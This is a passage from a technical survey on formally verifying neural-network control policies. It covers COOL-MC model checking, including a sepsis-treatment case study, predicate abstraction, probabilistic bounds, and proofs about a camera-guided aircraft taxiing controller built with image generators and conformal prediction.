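The tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) builds the Markov chain for a trained network. It runs the network on the initial state to get an action, looks up that action's possible next states in the PRISM model, and repeats this for each new state. When no new states remain, it passes the chain to Storm.

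COOL-MC runs the network without analysing it, so it needs no encoding of the ReLUs or bounds on the output and accepts any architecture. It also preserves the dependence between state and action, because it stores one action for each individual state. But the network must choose from a finite list of actions, and its choice may depend only on the current state.

Gross and colleagues tested COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the collision-avoidance environment, an agent has to avoid two obstacles on a grid.

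| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build the chain (s) | Time to check it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 | About 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 | About 0 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | Failed |

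On the frozen lake, the trained agent falls into the water with probability 0.18. A tool that reports only whether a fall is possible could not distinguish this agent from one that almost always falls in.

Fixing the policy removes 97 per cent of the states in the taxi environment but only 7 per cent in the 10 × 10 collision environment. The remaining chain has a million states, which equals 100³, the number of ways to place the agent and two obstacles on a grid of 100 cells. The larger grids follow the same pattern, so apparently every placement can occur under the trained policy. Fixing the policy still cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which is why Storm could check the chain although it had run out of memory on the full MDP. A third obstacle on the same grid would raise the number of placements to 100 million.

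The tool can also show what happens if a sensor is missing. For example, if a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, COOL-MC permits every action that the network would choose at any of these levels. Because there is again a choice of actions, the result is an MDP, and Storm computes the best and worst probabilities.

Engineers may train the policy in one simulator and verify it in a separate PRISM model, as Gross and colleagues did for the frozen lake. COOL-MC does not check that the two agree, so it would not detect a difference like the one Prebet and colleagues found in their simulated car's brakes.

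### A policy for treating sepsis

Gross's main case study in 2026 is a larger medical model, derived from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis. It has 717 states and 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. This MDP is small enough for Storm to solve completely. The survival probability ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best.

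The trained network has four layers of 512 neurons, more than any controller in the ARCH competition. COOL-MC reduced the model's 112,821 transitions to 35,045, and Storm calculated a survival probability of 0.8751, the best possible. This result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because Gross first trained the network to copy Storm's optimal policy, and in later training a safety mechanism replaced every action that was not optimal.

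Gross also tested which inputs the network uses. In 93.4 per cent of the states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours. The network may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, although it achieves the optimal survival probability in this model.

The calculated probability is exact only for the model. The model's transition probabilities come from treatment between 2001 and 2012, and each clinical state represents a cluster of patients. COOL-MC runs the network on the centre of each cluster, a list of 47 measurements. The network might choose a different treatment for a patient near the edge of a cluster, but the chain does not include that choice. An open-loop query, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls "step-wise", could cover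 a region around the centre, but only for a single decision.

Two other papers from March 2026 apply COOL-MC to different problems. *COOL-MC* (2026) models stocks of blood platelets in PRISM, with labels such as "empty" and "full". The other paper, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), covers maintenance of a network of bridges.

### Grouping states by predicates

Policy predicate abstraction analyzes groups of states instead of visiting states one at a time. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduces the method for JANI models with bounded integer variables. A predicate is a linear condition on these variables, such as x ≥ y. States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form a group, and the method computes which groups can follow which.

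Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. One action lowers x by 1 and is available whenever x ≥ y. To find out whether this action can lead out of the group x ≥ y, the tool gives a solver the following conditions:

- x ≥ y, so the current state is in the group and the action is available
- x′ = x − 1, where x′ is the next value of x
- x′ < y, so the next state is outside the group

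The solver finds a solution, for instance x = y = 1, but the query does not yet include the network. Policy predicate abstraction adds the network's equations and requires the network to give this action the highest score. If the network chooses the action only when x > y, no state satisfies all the conditions, so the abstraction no longer has a step between the groups.

The tool starts with the groups that contain initial states and adds their successors until no new group appears. If none of these groups contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for unlimited time. The states in these groups then form an inductive invariant, which someone had to supply for the previous section's methods.

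Each query contains one copy of the network, however long the system runs. Z3 was too slow for most of these queries, so Vinzent and colleagues used Marabou, which treats the variables as real numbers. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it returns x = 2.5, the tool keeps the result exact by using branch and bound, which reruns the query with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3.

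The 2022 version allowed the network to choose an unavailable action, which ended the run. A policy that got stuck immediately could therefore count as safe. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) restrict the choice to available actions. They report that their improvements make this version several orders of magnitude faster than a basic implementation, and nearly as fast as verification without the restriction. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends the method to policies that use collections of decision trees instead of neural networks.

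### Finding the predicates

The choice of predicates largely determines the running time. With few predicates, the groups are large and the solver has to analyse the network over a wide range of inputs, but the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers chose the predicates by hand, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes as a significant burden on users.

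Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automate the choice of predicates in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their tool starts with no predicates, which puts all states in one group, so the abstraction contains a path to an unsafe state. The tool then tries to reproduce that path with individual states. If the environment does not permit the steps, the tool adds predicates that rule them out.

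The path may also fail because the network chooses a different action. The tool then looks for another state in the same group where the network does choose the required action, and separates the two. For example, if the network chooses the action at x = 5 but not at x = 2, a suitable new predicate is x < 5. The tool also adds the conditions on earlier states that determine whether this predicate will hold. Each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, and the number of states is finite, so the process must eventually prove safety or find a real violation.

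The tests used 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving an eight-tile sliding puzzle and driving a loaded truck across a bridge. In the block-stacking task, a move can fail, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. Within 12 hours per network, the tool proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv, which received the networks as ordinary constraints, also found those 6 policies unsafe, 3 of them faster than the tool did, but proved none safe.

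The table gives the times for stacking blocks with policies that ignore the cost of moves, in seconds:

| Blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 13 | 82 |
| 6 | 255 | 281 | 5,934 |
| 8 | 29,156 | No result | No result |

The tool solved seven more problems when it used a heuristic to search first through groups that resembled the unsafe states. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, although two of the successful proofs for the sliding puzzle used more than 120. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) continues the work on choosing predicates to suit the policy.

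### Bounds on the probability of failure

The 2022 and 2023 versions of policy predicate abstraction ignore probabilities, so a policy counts as unsafe even if failure is very unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit. Repeating the check with different limits gives upper and lower bounds on this probability.

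Refinement becomes harder because a single path may not be enough to show a violation. In the four-state example under a1, the direct path to death has probability 0.6 and the path through state 1 has probability 0.08. If the limit is 0.65, neither path exceeds it alone, but their combined probability of 0.68 does. Vinzent and colleagues report that their method finds useful bounds and that encoding the networks for existing probabilistic model checkers was ineffective.

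*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) handles continuous states by grouping them into a finite number of regions. The method assumes that each state has only finitely many possible successors. Different states in one region can have different successors, so the regions form an MDP in which the choices represent uncertainty about the exact state. Bacci and Parker analyse this MDP with the model checker PRISM. The highest probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, over all the choices, is an upper bound for every state in the starting region.

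*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to networks that choose actions at random. A network may give an action different probabilities at different points in a region, so the method uses MILP to find lower and upper bounds on each action's probability. If the bounds are too far apart, the method can divide the region. The resulting model is an interval MDP, in which some probabilities are known only to lie in a range.

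In the four-state example, suppose state 0 stands for a region in which the network chooses a0 with probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and a1 otherwise. The probability of death is then between 0.95 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.167 and 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.248. A requirement of at most 0.25 therefore holds throughout the region, but a requirement of at most 0.2 remains undecided.

An ordinary network verifier can also do part of this work. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) studies an aircraft collision-avoidance system similar to VerticalCAS, but assigns a probability to each of the pilot's three possible accelerations. The method divides the state space into cells and uses the verifier to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. It then computes the highest probability of reaching a dangerous cell when any of those advisories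 may occur.

### When the states multiply

Enumeration and abstraction have different limits. COOL-MC runs the network once per reachable state, so it handled even the sepsis policy's 2,048 neurons without difficulty, but Storm failed on a chain of three million states. A cart balancing a pole has four continuous variables, and rounding each to one of 100 values would give 100 million states. Rounding would also change the environment, and someone would have to bound the resulting error.

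Abstraction can cover many states with one query, but each query requires analyzing the network. The largest networks that Vinzent and colleagues tested in 2022 and 2023 had only 128 hidden neurons. Grouping states also helps only if the states in a group behave alike.

The 2022 experiments compared abstraction with a simple enumeration program that had 4 GB of memory. On the block-stacking, puzzle and truck tasks, enumeration ran out of memory every time. With suitable predicates, abstraction proved the block-stacking policies safe, as well as 4,839 of the 4,900 groups of starting states in the puzzle. On a fourth task, driving a car around a small racetrack, enumeration took less than a second per network. Abstraction proved nothing there until its predicates distinguished every state, so it was effectively enumerating the states with a solver query for each step.

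## Aircraft taxiing by camera, where part of the environment has no equations

Model checkers and the other tools described so far need a complete description of the environment. Nobody can write one for a controller that steers by camera, because no equation gives the picture the camera will take from a given position. In the braking system that CLIPPER analysed, a trained network replaced the camera. Researchers at Stanford University had used the same approach a few years earlier for an aircraft taxiing along a runway.

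### Two equations and a missing step

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a controller that steers a Cessna using images from a camera on its right wing. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s. Its state consists of its distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the angle θ between its heading and the runway. The equations of motion are simple:

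ṗ = 5·sin θ, θ̇ = tan φ,

where φ is the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle in degrees, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. For example, an aircraft that is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead gets an angle of −3.7°, which turns it back towards the centreline at about 3.7° per second. The controller chooses a new angle once a second.

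No equations describe the step from state to image. Two images from the same p and θ can differ because skid marks and lighting vary, and a dash of the centreline may or may not be in view. An environment model therefore has to give a set of images for each state. The controller's images have 128 pixels, so describing this set directly would mean defining every combination of 128 brightness values that looks like a runway.

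### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of one runway, and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of competing networks. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator receives p, θ and two further numbers, called latent variables, which account for the differences between images from the same state. The latent variables have no preassigned meaning, and the generator learns how to use them during training.

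The generator that produced the best images had convolutional layers, which most verifiers could not handle. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy its images. They also tried training the plain network directly as a GAN, but it produced only views from between the centreline dashes.

Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128. A proof that covers a range of latent variables covers every image the generator can produce from that range. Katz and colleagues limited each latent variable to between −0.8 and 0.8, instead of the −1 to 1 used in training, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the training range.

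### From cells to a proof

The analysis covers distances up to 11 metres on either side of the centreline and headings up to 30° either way. Katz and colleagues divided each range into 128 parts, which gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, they used branch and bound with zonotopes to find the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network can produce.

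The next step combines these angles with the equations of motion. The new heading is largest when the old heading and the steering angle are both largest, so the method uses that pair for the upper bound and the two smallest values for the lower bound. It then counts every cell that overlaps the resulting box as a possible successor. This is sound, but it treats heading and steering angle as independent, the same mistake the engineer made by adding intervals in the example loop. The controller steers left when the aircraft points right, so the largest heading and the largest steering angle rarely occur together.

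To find the cells that can lead off the runway, the method first marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline. It then repeatedly marks any cell that has a marked successor, until no more cells can be marked. The unmarked cells form an inductive invariant, so an aircraft that starts in one of them stays on the runway indefinitely, as long as its camera produces only images that the generator can produce.

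Katz and colleagues show the safe cells on a map but give neither their total nor a running time. The undecided cells on the runway are those near its edges with the aircraft pointing outwards. Many of these states are actually unsafe. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing outwards at 20° moves about a metre further out in the next second, even if the network estimates its position perfectly.

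The aircraft also provably approaches the centreline. For starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10° of straight, the computed set shrinks for 16 seconds and then stays the same in a small region around the centre.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, repeated this second proof and reduced the false pairings. They first added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and analyzed the combined network with α,β-CROWN. The tool supports the tangent function, but the analysis failed because its initial bounds on the steering angle were loose enough to extend past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They then used exact star sets from nnenum for the network and a linear approximation with an error bound for the motion. They also tried unrolling two control periods before rounding the result to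 whole cells.

| Method | Cells in the final set | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Katz and colleagues | 661 | Not reported |
| One step, state and action linked | 383 | 51 |
| Two steps, state and action linked | 240 | 3,955 |

The times are totals over several machines. The extra precision changes little on the original problem, since all three methods prove that the aircraft approaches the centreline. It matters more with a controller that Cai and colleagues made weaker by training it for less time. The original method could not prove that this controller keeps the aircraft on the runway, but the other two could.

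### Why faster control is harder to verify

With the cell method, a controller that acts more often can be harder to verify. Suppose the aircraft points 10° away from the centreline. In a hundredth of a second it moves 9 millimetres sideways, about a twentieth of the width of a cell. The computed next states overlap the neighbouring cell slightly, and the method then counts that whole cell as reachable. If this happens at each of 100 steps, the computed set spreads by 17 metres in one second, while the aircraft moves less than one metre sideways.

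Cai and colleagues saw the same effect in the braking system. When they slowed its controller from 20 decisions a second to 5, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 3.5 per cent, even though simulations found slightly more unsafe cells.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues removed the control period by assuming a taxiing controller that acts continuously. Tools for differential equations cannot analyse a large network directly, so the researchers replaced it in each cell with a linear function of p and θ plus a bounded error. They built this approximation as follows:

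1. They simulate trajectories from the cell over a short time, draw a box around their start and end points, and enlarge it by a margin.
2. They fit a linear function to the network's steering angles in the box and use the largest deviations as the error bounds.
3. They give the linear function, its error bounds and the equations of motion to CORA, which computes the reachable states.
4. They check that these states stay inside the box throughout. If they do not, the researchers enlarge the box and start again.

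The time step no longer depends on how often the controller acts, so it can be long enough to avoid constant rounding to neighbouring cells. The linear function also preserves most of the link between state and action. For comparison, the researchers ran a version of their method with fixed control periods.

| Decisions per second | Cells proved to stay on the runway (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 89 |
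| 10 | 76 |
| 100 | 0 |
| Continuous | 84 |
| Continuous, with error bounds 10 per cent wider | 83 |

These percentages probably leave out the strips beyond the runway's edges, which make up 9 per cent of the original grid. If they included the strips, a result of 90 per cent would leave almost no room for the unsafe states near the edges.

The result for continuous control is much better than the one for 100 decisions a second, but it does not cover a real digital controller, for the same reason that immrax's proofs do not. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real controllers run neither continuously nor at a perfectly constant rate.

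### Checking the error bounds

The error bounds come from samples, so they must still be proved to hold between the samples. This is an open-loop query, which checks whether the network's steering angle stays within the bounds around the linear function for every state in the box and every permitted value of the latent variables.

The query compares an output with the inputs, but the tools accepted only conditions on inputs alone or outputs alone. To get around this, the researchers added a connection that copies the inputs to the network's output for α,β-CROWN, and wrote special code for nnenum. The tools still gave no answer for about 80 per cent of the cells. Most queries to α,β-CROWN ran out of time, even with a limit of 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with errors. For the remaining cells, the tools proved most of the bounds but refuted a few, where the true deviation was about 5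 per cent larger than the bound. The researchers then widened all the bounds by 10 per cent, which gave the last row of the table, but the tools did no better on the new queries.

The method therefore proves the figures of 84 and 83 per cent only if the sampled bounds are correct, which has not yet been proved. The same applies to the fixed-period results, which use bounds from the same procedure.

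ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues planned to submit the queries to VNN-COMP, and they appear to have done so. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a benchmark called LinearizeNN, which concerns the approximation of a controller and has four inputs and 203,000 parameters. These figures match the joined taxiing network. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), four tools each proved instance 30 in between 6 and 27 seconds. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, the fastest tool took 1.6 seconds on the instance with that number. These results suggest that many of the missing proofs are now feasible, but not that all of them are, because the competition can use only a small sample of the 16,384 cells and the organisers need instances that tools can solve in a reasonable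 time.

### Images the generator cannot produce

Even a complete proof about the joined network would have a more basic limit, because it would cover only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may capture others. The generator for the taxiing case copies another generator, which learned from a simulator's pictures of 200 metres of one runway. The proof does not cover snow, glare or a different airport. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

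Katz and colleagues mention an earlier study that found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. The network appears to be the one in their own proof. The study's finding and the proof can both be correct, because the generator learned from images without such noise.

Katz and colleagues proposed measuring how much the generator misses. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the most similar image the generator can produce for the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The generator's recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image. This measure clearly showed the failure of the network that produced only views from between the dashes. But it doesn't account for conditions missing from the training images, and a small difference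 in pixels can cause a large difference in steering, as the noise study shows.

### Tests of newer generators

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, tested the taxiing generators on images not used in training. They compared these generators with their own "world models", which are trained to generate images of the scene from the state and a few latent variables with a physical meaning, such as the lighting. A range of values for these variables corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can understand. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the images are identical.

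| Taxiing model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Plain ReLU copy used in the proofs | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Small world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Larger world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |

The ReLU copy of the generator, simplified for the verifier, is about as accurate as the original. The generator for the grey-image version of the braking system did much worse, with a similarity of only 0.449. In the same paper, Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells of that system, including those that CLIPPER had left open. They proved 6,536 safe and found violations in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on graphics processors. Working backwards from the unsafe states settled more cells than any other technique. However, these results apply to a generator that reproduces the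 camera's view poorly. With a more accurate world model for colour images, the team had settled just over 80 per cent of the cells.

Similarity between images matters only if it leads to similar steering. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, therefore compared whole trajectories. They argue that latent variables without a physical meaning make the verifier consider images that no camera would take, so their generator has no such variables. They also trained it to produce images on which the controller acts as it would on the true image. In the mountain car task, trajectories with this generator differed from those with the simulator's camera by 0.07 per cent of the state's range on average, compared with 3.5 per cent for a GAN. In a braking task the improvement was small, from 5.3 to 4.5 per cent.

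A generator without latent variables produces one image for each state. On the runway, it would show the centreline dash in one fixed place for each p and θ, so a proof would not cover views with the dash elsewhere. The trajectory comparison also gives averages over 20 starts, which do not bound the error on any particular run.

### Bounding the error instead of drawing the image

Another approach is to leave out the image, assume a bound on the error in the network's estimate of the state, and prove that the loop is safe for every error within that bound. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calls such an assumption a perception contract. Suppose the controller in the example loop reads x with an error of up to 0.2. Its action, and therefore the next state, is then off by up to 0.1. The state never leaves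 [−1, 1], as with the learned model that was wrong by the same amount. This proof holds for any camera and any weather in which the error is at most 0.2.

The bound has to come from data. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) obtain it with conformal prediction, which ranks the errors from recorded runs. Suppose engineers record 99 runs and note the largest error in each. For a new run under the same conditions, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the largest error will not exceed the 95th smallest of the 99. Because errors depend on the state (images may blur at high speed, for instance), the researchers divide the states into regions with separate bounds, then compute reachable sets with Taylor models. On a mountain car with a camera and a small racing car with laser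 sensors, these state-dependent bounds gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

This guarantee holds with a stated probability for randomly drawn starts, whereas Katz and colleagues' proof covers every start in a safe cell. However, the errors can come from a real camera, and image size hardly matters because the method only runs the network. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to simulated taxiing with 240 × 320-pixel colour images, although it reduces the aircraft's state to 15 combinations of position and heading. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), which uses an image generator, still requires fairly low-resolution greyscale images.

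A bound measured in clear weather may not hold in fog. Peper and colleagues estimate whether a model still applies in a new environment. They first build an interval MDP from recorded runs and use a model checker to bound the probability of failure. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate how likely its transition probabilities are to lie within the model's intervals. The result might be a 90 per cent chance that the model still applies and, if it does, at most a 5 per cent chance of failure. In tests that included a mountain car, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. It needs data from the new environment, so it cannot assess conditions that nobody has yet recorded.
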